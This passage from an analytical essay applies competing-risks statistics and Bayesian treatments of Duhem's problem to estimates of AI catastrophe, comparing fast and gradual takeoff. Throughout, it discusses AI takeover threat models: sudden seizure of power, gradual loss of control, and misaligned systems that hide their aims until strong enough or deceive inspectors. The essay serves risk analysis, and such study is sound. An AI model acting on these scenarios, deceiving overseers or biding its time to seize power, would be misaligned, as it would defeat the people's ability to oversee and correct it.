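Bernoulli then recalculated the table without smallpox, one year at a time. The disease kills about 17 children in the first year, so without it 1,017 would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. In the second year, other diseases kill 133 of the 1,000. He assumed they would kill the same proportion of the 1,017, or about 135. By age 24, only 79.7 more people are alive than in the original table, because the other 18.6 whom smallpox would have killed have died of something else.

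So 79.7 is the exclusive share of smallpox among deaths before 24. This share depends on the age at which one stops counting. Over a whole lifetime it is zero, since everyone who escapes smallpox eventually dies of another cause. The gain is then entirely in years of life. Bernoulli calculated that life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

The cutoff date matters for AI risk as well. If sudden takeover would come in the 2030s and gradual loss of control would take until 2070, then ruling out sudden takeover lowers the probability of catastrophe before 2040 by nearly all the probability assigned to that route. It lowers the probability of catastrophe before 2100 by less, because gradual loss of control could cause the same damage by then. Two people could disagree about how far the total should fall because they have different dates in mind.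 Even where the total doesn't fall, a later catastrophe leaves people more time to look for a way to prevent it.

Bernoulli wrote that deaths from other diseases are "undoubtedly proportional" to the number of people alive, whether or not they have had smallpox. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, call this independence the key assumption of his model and report recent evidence that it needs modification. If smallpox mostly killed frail children who would soon have died of something else, abolishing it would have gained less than he calculated. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, an early critic of Bernoulli's paper, also treated the causes of death as independent in his own method, which works for any disease because it needs only the number of survivors and the deaths from that disease at each age.

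Demographers still make the same assumption. *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy* estimates how much longer people would live without a given cause of death, using a method that requires the causes to be independent. *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke*, a review article, notes that causes count as independent only if they have no risk factors in common, and names smoking as a prominent risk factor for heart disease, stroke and several cancers. Misaligned goals are a shared risk factor for the routes in the same way. A smoker who escapes a heart attack is more likely than other people to die of lung cancer, so a calculation that assumes independence will overstate how much longer people would live if heart disease were cured. In the two-route example, the same mistake would make the fall in the total 0.16 instead of 0.10.

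### Why a record of causes can't settle it

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that the ages and causes of death alone can't show whether the causes are independent, however many deaths one observes.

In the standard model, every individual has a potential age at death for each cause, the age at which they would die if that were the only danger. Observers see only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis showed that some set of independent causes could produce exactly the same record, whatever the record is. Infinitely many sets of dependent causes could produce it too. An independent model can therefore always match the data, so when researchers assumed independence and found a match, as they often did, the match was no evidence of independence.

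The error can be large. Tsiatis gives an artificial example with two causes of death, in which individuals who would survive a long time against one cause tend to die early from the other. With one choice of numbers, an individual exposed only to the first cause would have a 37 percent chance of surviving to age 10 (in arbitrary units). An analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate 14 percent, and would therefore badly underestimate the benefit of abolishing the second cause.

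The same thing can happen with routes to catastrophe. Suppose someone could watch 100 possible futures and saw 20 end in sudden takeover, 10 in a gradual loss of control and 70 without a catastrophe. If sudden takeover were impossible, there would be 10 catastrophes if people kept control in all of the 20 futures, 20 if they gradually lost it in half of them, as in the shared-premise example, and 30 if they gradually lost it in all of them. All three totals are consistent with what the person saw, because a future that ends in sudden takeover doesn't show whether people would have handed over control later.

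Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, showed that statisticians can overcome the problem in two common types of model if they also have suitable data on explanatory variables, meaning measured characteristics that affect the risks. This is some help in medicine, which has many patients who differ in measurable ways, but there is no comparable collection of civilisations that have built advanced AI. Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment needs a closer analysis of the biology. For AI risk, the equivalent is to ask why each route would succeed and which of those reasons also apply to the other routes.

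### A limit that doesn't depend on the overlap

The record of causes at least limits the answer. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss a machine that can fail in two ways. They credit Peterson with bounds on how long it would last if only one kind of failure were possible. These bounds hold however the two kinds of failure are related. A simple version of the same idea works for routes to catastrophe.

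Let T be the total probability of catastrophe, and let q be the share of catastrophes that would come by route A, with each one counted only under the route that causes it. The remaining catastrophes, a share of 1 − q, come by other routes, and ruling out A does nothing to prevent them. The new total is therefore at least (1 − q)T, which means that

fall ≤ qT

The total may fall by much less than this, because other routes can cause some of the catastrophes that A would have caused. It can't fall by more unless the evidence against A also makes the other routes less likely.

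Bernoulli's figures fit the pattern. Of the 1,300 children, 728 die before the age of 24, and smallpox kills 98.3 of them, or 13.5 percent. Abolishing smallpox can't reduce these deaths by more than 13.5 percent, and Bernoulli calculated that it would reduce them by 10.9 percent.

If someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30 percent and thinks a quarter of that would come by sudden takeover, ruling out sudden takeover can lower the total to no less than 22.5 percent. They can work this out without knowing how the routes overlap. They need only the share, which researchers can ask about in surveys. If the evidence only lowers their credence in fast takeoff from 50 to 20 percent, a drop of three fifths, the total falls by three fifths of what it would lose if fast takeoff were impossible. That is at most 4.5 points, which leaves the total at 25.5 percent or higher.

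Ruling out a route also changes the shares of the routes that remain. In the example with 100 futures, the gradual route accounts for a third of the catastrophes at first and for all of them once sudden takeover is impossible, even if the evidence gives no new reason to expect a gradual catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a measure that prevents the more recoverable catastrophes similarly makes the remaining ones look worse on average, even though the overall risk has fallen. They therefore recommend comparing joint probabilities, such as the probability that a catastrophe occurs and is permanent.

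How close the limit is to the actual fall depends on which route tends to come first. Suppose sudden takeover always happens before people could lose control gradually. In the shared-premise example, sudden takeover then causes every catastrophe it could, which is 0.20 of the total of 0.30, and the gradual route causes the other 0.10. If we rule out the gradual route, the limit is 0.10 and the total falls by that full amount, because the gradual route causes a catastrophe only where sudden takeover has failed. If we rule out sudden takeover, the limit is 0.20 but the total falls by only 0.10, because the gradual route would later cause half of those catastrophes. Someone who believes two thirds of catastrophes would come by sudden takeover, and who cuts their estimate from 30 to 10 percent when they stop believing in fast takeoff, has in this case cut it by twice as much as they should.

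## Evidence that also reaches the shared premises

In the calculations so far, evidence against sudden takeover has left the probability of misaligned goals at 0.4. Whether that is right depends on what someone has learned. They may have evidence that takeoff will not be fast, they may have lived through the period in which sudden takeover was possible and seen no catastrophe, or they may have found a flaw in the argument that made them expect a fast takeoff. People might describe any of these by saying that the fast scenario hasn't held up, but each calls for a different change in the total probability of catastrophe.

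### A false premise and a catastrophe that never came

This example uses the same numbers as before (s = 0.4, a = b = 0.5) and assumes that sudden takeover has only two uncertain premises, misaligned goals and fast takeoff, so a is the probability of fast takeoff. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AI systems have misaligned goals in 40. Takeoff is fast in half of those 40 and in half of the other 60.

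| | Fast takeoff | No fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | 20 | 20 |
| Intended goals | 30 | 30 |

Someone who learns that takeoff will not be fast can cross out the whole left column. That leaves 50 futures, 20 of them with misaligned goals, so s is still 0.4. People gradually lose control in 10 of those 20, so the total probability of catastrophe falls from 0.30 to 10 in 50, or 0.20.

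Someone who learns only that sudden takeover didn't happen can cross out just the 20 futures in the top left cell. Of the 80 that remain, 20 have misaligned goals, so s falls to 0.25. The total is now 10 in 80, or 0.125. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The chance of no sudden takeover was 50 percent if goals are misaligned and 100 percent if they are not, so the ratio is 1/2. This changes the odds of misaligned goals from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, and half of that is 0.125.

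The same ten catastrophes remain in both cases, but they are a smaller share of 80 futures than of 50. The extra 30 are futures in which takeoff is fast but harmless because AI systems have the goals people intended. Learning that takeoff will not be fast rules out these 30 futures. They remain possible if we learn only that there was no takeover, and they are then a reason for optimism about AI systems' goals.

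Depending on the order in which the news arrives, ruling out a fast takeoff can therefore raise the total probability of catastrophe. A person who sees no takeover lowers their total to 0.125. If they then learn that takeoff was never fast, they should raise it to 0.20, because the slow pace fully explains why nothing happened and leaves them no reason to credit good alignment.

The opposite discovery, that takeoff is fast and still no system takes over, would reassure them. In the earlier example, a = 0.5 came from an 80 percent chance of fast takeoff and a 62.5 percent chance that the remaining premises hold. If goals are misaligned, a fast takeoff had only a 37.5 percent chance of ending without a takeover, so this discovery would lower s to 0.2 and the total to 0.10.

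All this assumes that the route really had its chance. Suppose that, given misaligned goals, sudden takeover had a 5 percent chance of coming in the years that have passed and a 45 percent chance of coming later. The quiet years then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and the total falls only from 0.30 to about 0.29. If the AI systems of those years could not have taken power whatever their goals, the quiet years are no evidence at all. (For catastrophes that would leave no survivors, it is also disputable whether people can treat their own survival as evidence in this way.)

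### Duhem's problem

When a catastrophe doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show which premise was false. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics. In a passage quoted at the start of Mayo's *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), he writes that a physicist can never test an isolated hypothesis, only a whole group of them. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has observable consequences only in combination with others, such as assumptions about instruments or outside influences. Scientists can therefore always keep the hypothesis they care about and blame one of these auxiliary assumptions. Duhem thought that no rule could tell them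 when to do so and that they ultimately appeal to their intuition, as Ivanova puts it.

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, have tried to do better. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, separates the effect of learning that the hypotheses are not all true from anything else the result may show. For two independent premises with probabilities s and a, learning only that they are not both true gives

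new s = s(1 − a)/(1 − sa)

new a = a(1 − s)/(1 − sa)

The probability of misaligned goals falls from s = 0.4 to 0.25, as in the table of futures, and the probability of fast takeoff falls from a = 0.5 to 0.375. The premise that was less probable to begin with loses the larger proportion of its probability.

When a prediction fails, we usually observe what happened instead, and that observation can shift nearly all the blame to one premise. The philosopher Jon Dorling showed this in 1979 with an episode from astronomy. Observations showed the moon slowly speeding up, and Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory. Then Adams found a mathematical error in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Scientists kept Newton's theory and gave up an assumption they had thought plausible, that influences such as tidal friction were too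 weak to matter.

Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If the tides matter, the observation is about equally probable whether Newton's theory is right or wrong. If they don't, Newton's theory rules the observation out, and only about one in fifty of its rivals (weighted by how plausible scientists found them) would produce an effect of this kind. Only the ratios between these probabilities of the observation affect the result, so one can set the largest to 1.

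| | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, tides negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, tides matter | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Newton wrong, tides negligible | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| Newton wrong, tides matter | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Newton's theory is true in 0.36 of this, so its probability is 0.36/0.4012 = 0.897, hardly less than before. The probability of the assumption about tides drops from 0.6 to 0.003. If the astronomers had used only the fact that the two hypotheses are not both true, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.78 and that of the assumption about tides to 0.13. The main weakness of applying Strevens's formula on its own is that it is right only if the observation gives no further information about the premises, and here it gives a great deal.

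In a follow-up paper, *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) found that the survival of Newton's theory depends much less than he had supposed on its starting out more probable than the assumption. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. The theory survives because its rivals couldn't explain the observation either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain rising living standards, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

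The best-known critic of this approach, the philosopher Deborah Mayo, calls it a homework problem in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), in which one is given the verdict that scientists reached and must find probabilities that produce it. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the assumption reverses the verdict, so the calculation can't show which verdict is right. She also doubts the 0.9 for Newton's theory, since it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of. In her view, the observation alone shows at most that scientists lacked grounds to blame Newton's theory. To claim that the tides were responsible, they needed to test that claim separately, and their confidence in Newton's theory had no bearing on whether the claim passed.

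Dorling's conclusion holds for any probability of the assumption about tides from a little below one half to about 0.99, and he argues that this makes it stable. This doesn't answer Mayo, because exchanging all the numbers is a much larger change. She seems right that Bayes's theorem can't settle where the error lies if people disagree about the inputs. Someone who needs a figure for total risk still has to decide how much to lower the probability of each premise, and Dorling's method at least shows that they have to judge how well each combination of premises explains what they observed. Where they can test a premise separately, as Mayo recommends, they should do that first.

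### A failed prediction from misaligned goals and fast takeoff

Suppose someone argues that if AI systems have misaligned goals and takeoff is fast, some system will try to seize power within a year of the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. The year passes without an attempt. The table shows how the probabilities of the two premises and the total probability of catastrophe change, depending on what else observers learn that year.

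| What observers learn | Misaligned goals | Fast takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the year begins) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only that there was no attempt | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Also that AI capability hardly rose | 0.395 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Also that AI systems passed up many unguarded chances to gain influence | 0.007 | 0.497 | 0.003 |

The last two rows use Dorling's method, with a factor of 1/50. In the third row, this is the chance that observers would see capability hardly rise if takeoff were fast, which would happen only if their measurements were badly wrong. The evidence therefore counts almost entirely against fast takeoff, and the total ends very close to 0.20, its value if observers had simply learned that takeoff is not fast.

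In the last row, the factor of 1/50 is the chance that systems with misaligned goals would leave so many opportunities unused. This lowers the probability of misaligned goals, which both routes require, so the gradual route loses probability along with the sudden one. But 1/50 is hard to defend. A system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would also leave small opportunities alone. If the factor is 1/2 instead, the probability of misaligned goals falls only to 0.14 and the total to 0.07. Mayo's complaint applies because two people can watch the same well-behaved systems and end up with totals of 7 percent and 0.3 percent if they disagree about how a deceptive system would behave.

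The prediction also relies on auxiliary assumptions. A misaligned system might wait longer than a year or make an attempt that nobody notices. If the chance of a visible attempt within the year was only 50 percent, even with misaligned goals and a fast takeoff, then seeing no attempt lowers the probability of misaligned goals from 0.40 to 0.33 and that of a fast takeoff from 0.50 to 0.44. Sudden takeover also remains possible, and the total falls to 0.22 instead of 0.125. People who make such predictions can reduce later disagreement by saying in advance how long they expect a misaligned system to wait.

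### When an argument turns out to be bad

Someone who finds a mistake in an argument for fast takeoff may have learned nothing about takeoff itself. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, which is later information that defeats a reason for a belief. In his example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist called Herbert then tells them that some are not. Herbert's testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next, a reliable friend tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This is an *undercutting* defeater of the inference from Herbert's testimony. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident, but it leaves Herbert's testimony as only weak evidence that some are not. The Stanford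 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in the case at hand.

Scott Sturgeon criticizes Pollock's account, arguing that undercutting works only together with a person's beliefs about what their own belief is based on. *Undercutting Defeat* accepts this for beliefs that don't rest on inference, but defends roughly Pollock's picture for those that do. A belief in fast takeoff that rests on an argument is inferential.

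Undercutting an argument cancels its likelihood ratio. Suppose two people both give fast takeoff 50 percent after reading the same argument about self-improving AI. One started at 20 percent and gave the argument a likelihood ratio of 4, while the other started at 40 percent and gave it a ratio of 1.5. If both discover that the argument is worthless, they return to 20 and 40 percent, and their total probabilities of catastrophe fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and 0.28, respectively. By contrast, a finding that counts against fast takeoff with a ratio of 1/4 would take both of them from 50 percent to 20 if they still accepted the argument.

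So refuting an argument for a premise can't by itself push the premise's probability below what it was without that argument, and that probability need not be low. For example, someone who gives up on the intelligence explosion still has Sotala's other two fast routes. Similarly, for the slow routes, if the few blog posts Garfinkel mentioned turned out to be worthless, that would be no reason to think people will keep control of AI.

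There is an exception when many able people have looked for a good argument for a claim without success, and someone would probably have found one by now if the claim were true. Their failure is then some evidence that the claim is false. How strong this evidence is depends on how easy the argument should have been to find, which is hard to judge for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

A bad argument may also have supported more than one premise. People often cite human evolution in debates about AI, and some take it to show both that intelligence can rise abruptly and that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. Someone who decides that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning has to withdraw both conclusions. If this takes fast takeoff from 0.5 back to 0.4 and misaligned goals from 0.4 back to 0.3, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.21. Withdrawing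 only the conclusion about takeoff would have lowered it to 0.28. Most of the loss therefore comes from the premise about misaligned goals, which the person may not have had in mind when they gave up the argument.

### Which observations bear on speed alone

Some observations about takeoff speed also bear on whether AI systems will have misaligned goals, even though the first seems to be a question about engineering and economics and the second a question about training. Other observations bear on only one of the two. The table gives examples, none of them decisive, with a judgement about which way each one points.

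| Observation | Fast takeoff | Misaligned goals | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, power plants and data centres take years to build | Less likely | Unchanged | They limit how quickly AI can grow, whatever goals training gives it |
| AI research depends on long experiments | Less likely | Unchanged | A cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results |
| Each advance takes more research effort than the last | Less likely | Unchanged | Self-improvement slows down, but the goals of the improved systems could be anything |
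| Firms are slow to adopt AI that would save them money | Less likely, for the economy as a whole | Unchanged | Slow adoption delays economic change, but it also suggests weak competitive pressure |
| General ability turns out to be a patchwork of separately learned skills | Less likely | Less likely | No single advance improves everything, and a patchwork may not pursue one aim across all its skills |
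| AI systems lose track of long tasks | Less likely | Less likely, for now | They can't run research projects alone, and they can't pursue a hidden aim for long either |
| Near-human systems work for years and inspectors find no hidden aims | Less likely | Less likely | A fast takeoff would not leave years at this level, and inspectors would probably have caught some misaligned systems |
| Inspectors repeatedly catch weak systems deceiving their overseers, over several years | Less likely | More likely | A fast takeoff leaves little time to catch weak systems, but deception is direct evidence of bad goals |

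The simple view is right about physical limits. A shortage of electricity would slow down well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems alike, so someone who lowers their credence in fast takeoff for this reason can use the calculation with s fixed. (Slower progress might still change s by giving people more time to correct the systems' goals, but that would be an effect of the slow pace, separate from what the shortage shows about training.)

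Slow adoption is not evidence about whether AIs will have misaligned goals, but it does affect another shared premise. If firms go years without adopting AI that would save them money, competition is evidently not forcing them to hand over decisions, and the gradual route depends on that pressure. Suppose slow adoption lowers a and b from 0.5 to 0.4 each. The total falls to 0.26, compared with 0.28 if only a had changed. An economist who cites slow adoption as an argument against fast takeoff therefore also gives a reason to worry less about gradual loss of control.

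The rows on patchwork ability and long tasks concern how AI systems work, which affects both how fast they could improve and what goals they could have. People who keep s fixed in response to this evidence will lower their total too little. The evidence from long tasks may not last, though. If later systems can stay on a task for months, anyone who lowered s because earlier systems couldn't should raise it again.

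Catching weak AI systems in deception can make misaligned goals more probable and fast takeoff less probable. Suppose the record of caught deception is twice as probable if AI systems have misaligned goals as if they don't, and two thirds as probable with fast takeoff as without it. The probability of misaligned goals then rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and the probability of fast takeoff falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The total probability of catastrophe rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Someone who updated only the probability of fast takeoff would have lowered the total to 0.28.

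## Gradual takeoff as the alternative, and whether it is safer

Takeoff can't be both fast and gradual, so someone who lowers their probability of one usually raises their probability of the other. If their probability of fast takeoff falls from 50 to 20 percent, their probability of gradual takeoff rises from 50 to 80 percent. Whether this should reassure them depends on how dangerous they think gradual takeoff is.

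Let f be the probability of fast takeoff. Let d(fast) be the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and d(gradual) the probability of catastrophe if it is gradual. Then

total = f·d(fast) + (1 − f)·d(gradual)

Here d(fast) covers everything that could go wrong after a fast takeoff, including a slow loss of control in futures where no system seizes power suddenly. If f changes and the two risks stay the same, then

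change in the total = change in f × [d(fast) − d(gradual)]

In the two-route example with s = 0.4 and a = b = 0.5, a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe whenever AI systems have misaligned goals, so d(fast) is 0.4. A gradual takeoff ends in catastrophe in half of those cases, so d(gradual) is 0.2. The table compares this pair of risks with three others that also give an initial total of 0.30.

| d(fast) | d(gradual) | Total if f = 0.5 | Total if f = 0.2 |
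|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Four people with these views could accept the same evidence about takeoff and end up with estimates ranging from 12 to 36 percent. Only someone who thinks gradual takeoff is completely safe should cut their estimate in proportion to f. If gradual takeoff is the riskier of the two, evidence against fast takeoff should raise the estimate. If fast takeoff is riskier, evidence about speed can't bring the total below d(gradual), so someone at 30 percent who doubts fast takeoff most needs an estimate of d(gradual).

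Some of the probability may go to the possibility that AI never gets far past human ability. Suppose 10 of the 30 points go there and that outcome carries no risk. The total risk is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.22 instead of 0.24. An argument that progress will stall is therefore more reassuring than an argument that it will be gradual, although people use both against fast takeoff.

### Time to find and correct faults

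People who think gradual takeoff is safer usually argue that it leaves time for trial and error. If each system is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, it will probably behave similarly, and developers can use a system they already trust to inspect the new one.

Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defends the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the comments contain a long exchange about how much the time in a gradual takeoff is worth. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supposes that AI moderately speeds up AI research by late 2028, outperforms the best human programmers by late 2029, and can take over all safety research in late 2030. If the systems aren't secretly working against the researchers, he expects safety research to go about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI in the first of these two years, and 4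 times as fast in the second. Researchers would then get 6.5 years' worth of research on systems fairly close to the dangerous ones. If AI passed through the same stages in two months, they would get about half a year's worth.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, doubts in the same comments that this research would be enough. He expects people to learn too little from weak systems before they face one whose mistakes would be fatal. Steady progress also doesn't guarantee small steps. If capability grows exponentially, the gap between each generation and the next keeps widening.

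Greenblatt hopes that developers can use ordinary trial and error to align AI systems that are slightly better than humans at safety research, and that these systems can then align their successors. Soares doubts that a lot of work by weaker systems would add up to a solution, or that people could tell which proposals were on the right track. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, replies to Soares that much will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence, and that these changes reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough.

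Soares's doubts are a reason to raise d(gradual), but they apply at least as strongly to fast takeoff, where researchers have less time for the same work. If Greenblatt's plan has any chance of working, the extra time makes gradual takeoff at least slightly safer in this respect.

### Warnings from smaller failures

A long takeoff also gives people a chance to become alarmed, because weaker systems do real work for years and some of them fail in public. An accident that kills many people without threatening humanity's survival could lead everyone to expect extensive safety measures for AI, as accidents at nuclear power plants did for nuclear power.

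For a warning to prevent a catastrophe, a failure that reveals the danger has to happen in time, people have to understand what it means, and their response has to work. If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, warnings prevent only about a third of the catastrophes they could in principle prevent. That would still be a large reduction in d(gradual), and a very fast takeoff offers little chance of a similar reduction.

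People may also draw the wrong lesson from a long takeoff. Each year that AI becomes more capable and nothing terrible happens makes the people who warned about it look alarmist. Discounting their warnings for this reason is reasonable only to the extent that the AI systems of those years could have done great harm if their goals had been bad.

Gradual takeoff also lacks an obvious moment to decide whether to proceed. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN's particle collisions, scientists reviewed whether the collisions could cause a disaster. In both cases, there was one step that somebody could have refused to take. If AI improves through fifty releases with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each, the combined risk is about 40 percent, but no single release looks worth stopping. Spreading the same progress over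 many releases lowers the risk only if people learn from each release and apply the lessons to the next.

### More developers and more competition

In a fast takeoff, one developer may be so far ahead that the outcome depends on its competence. A gradual takeoff gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to notice a dangerous project and intervene. If one system then goes wrong, other developers, governments and AI systems may be able to contain it.

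However, having more developers creates more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a single developer has a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system after a fast takeoff, and that such a system would then take over. Suppose also that a gradual takeoff produces ten developers, each with only a 3 percent chance because they have had longer to find faults. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds a misaligned system is 26 percent. For the ten to be as safe as the one, others would have to contain roughly two thirds of the failures.

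The failures may well not be independent. If all ten developers use the same method, a flaw in it would make their systems fail together. The chance of any failure is then close to 3 percent, but a failure would leave no aligned system to help contain it.

The ten developers are also under pressure from one another. Each can lose customers or military advantage by spending another six months on tests, even if all of them would prefer to wait. A developer with a long lead has time for the tests, but nothing forces it to run them. The pressure continues after someone builds an aligned system, because a system that respects people's independence and curiosity may not stop them from building a less safe one or from changing its goals for the worse.

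Competition is therefore a better reason than Soares's doubts to think that gradual takeoff could be more dangerous than fast takeoff. It makes developers less careful and pushes firms and states to hand over decisions to AI, as in the slow routes that Christiano and Sotala describe. But firms and states can also race before a fast takeoff, so only the additional pressure under gradual takeoff counts against it.

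### Dependence on AI

Few people check a calculator's arithmetic by hand, because they are much more likely to make a mistake than it is. If a calculator were subtly wrong once in a thousand times, most of its users would never find out. As AI becomes more reliable, it becomes more sensible for people to accept its answers and harder for them to notice the ones they should have questioned. After twenty years of this, few people might still know how to do the work themselves.

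Dependence on AI also makes it harder to stop using it. Societies have given up technologies before, but mostly when the harm was visible and continuing or when they lost little by doing so. A country that runs its hospitals, power grid and armed forces with AI would lose a great deal by giving it up. This is part of why Christiano's influence-seeking systems are dangerous.

On the other hand, people tend to take more care with things they depend on. Engineers put far more effort into the safety of a power grid than the safety of a chatbot, and a slow transition gives people time to maintain manual backups and train staff to use them. Whether firms would pay for backups they hardly ever use depends, again, on competition.

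Dependence matters less after a fast takeoff, since a system that can take power by force needn't wait until people rely on it. Gradual takeoff therefore has a source of danger that fast takeoff mostly lacks, but d(gradual) is the higher of the two only if this and the extra competition outweigh the danger of sudden takeover.

### Faults that extra time doesn't reveal

The arguments about time and warnings depend on people noticing faults if they have long enough to look. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that they do in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022). The top-rated portable air conditioner he found on Amazon, with 4.7 stars, had a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window through the hose, so outside air, usually hot, leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose would avoid the problem. Buyers felt cool air in front of the machine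 and gave it five stars, and even the one-star reviews didn't mention the air leaking in.

Wentworth concludes that people fix major problems only when the problems are obvious, and that waiting doesn't make them obvious. His examples include charities that achieve little and medical findings that don't replicate. AI could make this much worse, because a very capable system trained to produce results people approve of will optimize entirely for results that look good. On his view, the hard part of alignment is faults that nobody can see from a system's behaviour, so trial and error helps mainly with the easy part. He therefore says he doesn't much care about takeoff speeds, which implies that d(fast) and d(gradual) are nearly equal.

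Christiano replied that people can paper over alignment problems for a long time, but that the air conditioner is a poor example. He estimated the efficiency loss at 25 to 30 percent and guessed that buyers overrate the machine by only about 10 percent on average, since they care most about the room they are in. Many may prefer a cheaper machine that is easier to set up. Wentworth answered that the official US efficiency rating overstates these machines' efficiency, because 80 percent of its weight goes to a test in which the outside air is only 3°F warmer than the inside air. He later announced an experiment in *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022) to check whether the design is so inefficient that buyers would have paid for a second hose if they had recognised the problem. According to Christiano, the loss proved too hard to measure.

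One hand-picked appliance can't show how common hidden faults are, but the dispute bears on gradual takeoff in another way. Regulators knew about the leaking air, manufacturers resisted a rating that took account of it, and the machines stayed on sale. The fault persisted for reasons closer to competitive pressure than to ignorance. Another commenter made a similar point about viruses, which have been killing people for millennia, yet governments still haven't taken some of the obvious precautions. Wentworth conceded that people might fail to solve even the obvious problems.

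The more important disagreement was over how quickly people run out of problems they can find. In Wentworth's simple model, a group of people with fixed skills can find 80 percent of the problems in a system but never the other 20 percent, because they won't think to ask the right questions. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. After 31 weeks they have found 77.5 percent of all problems, and almost two years later they have found 79.4 percent.

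A commenter replied that extra time can still help, because nobody can be sure that a fatal fault is among those that people will never find. A formula makes this precise. Let u be the probability that at least one fatal fault is of this kind. If there is none, let r be the probability that people miss a fatal fault in the time they have. Then

probability that a fatal fault remains = u + (1 − u)r

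Suppose r is 0.5 in a fast takeoff and 0.1 in a gradual one. With u = 0.3, a gradual takeoff lowers the probability of a remaining fault from 65 to 37 percent. With u = 0.9, the probability falls only from 95 to 91 percent. Wentworth thinks it would take a miracle for there to be no fatal hidden faults, so his u is very high. Someone who is less sure of this should expect the extra time to matter more.

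Another commenter asked why people would find so early nearly all the problems they will ever find. If nobody has noticed a problem after six months, such problems may just typically take a year or more to notice. The Romans didn't know how malaria spreads, but they eventually connected it with bad air. Alignment researchers are also more likely to ask unusual questions than people shopping for an air conditioner. Wentworth answered that a coin that lands heads fifty times in a row is more likely to have two heads than a tiny chance of tails. Similarly, a problem that has escaped notice for months is probably one that people will never notice. The commenter accepted that some problems stay hidden forever, but replied that the rest don't necessarily come to light within a week. The commenter seems right, since the problems that stay hidden forever set a minimum for the risk but don't determine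 how fast the risk approaches it.

Wentworth also allows that more time would help researchers develop mathematical tools that could let them see inside AI systems and find the hidden faults. He only doubts that they need years of experiments with weaker AI to do it. When the first commenter suggested that AI could help with alignment, Wentworth replied that by the time AI is good enough to speed up the hard parts, it will already have improved itself explosively.

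That reply assumes a fast takeoff. If takeoff is gradual, as we must suppose when estimating d(gradual), AI systems able to help with alignment exist for years before anything far more capable does. They may still fail to help, for reasons such as those Soares gives, but not for lack of time. So Wentworth's argument is a good reason to think the gap between d(fast) and d(gradual) is smaller than people who trust in trial and error suppose, but it doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

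### Slow progress as a sign that research is hard

Takeoff might be gradual because each advance in AI research takes more work than the last. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suggested in the comments on Raemon's post that in that case alignment research would probably get harder too.

He was responding to a calculation by Greenblatt. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had doubted that anyone could get enough alignment work out of AI systems without first slowing AI development. Greenblatt answered with rough numbers for a company that spends 5 percent of its resources on safety and the rest on capability. Writing under *The title is reasonable*, he divides the problem into two parts: aligning the first AI systems that people could hand all safety research over to, and then having those systems keep their successors aligned.

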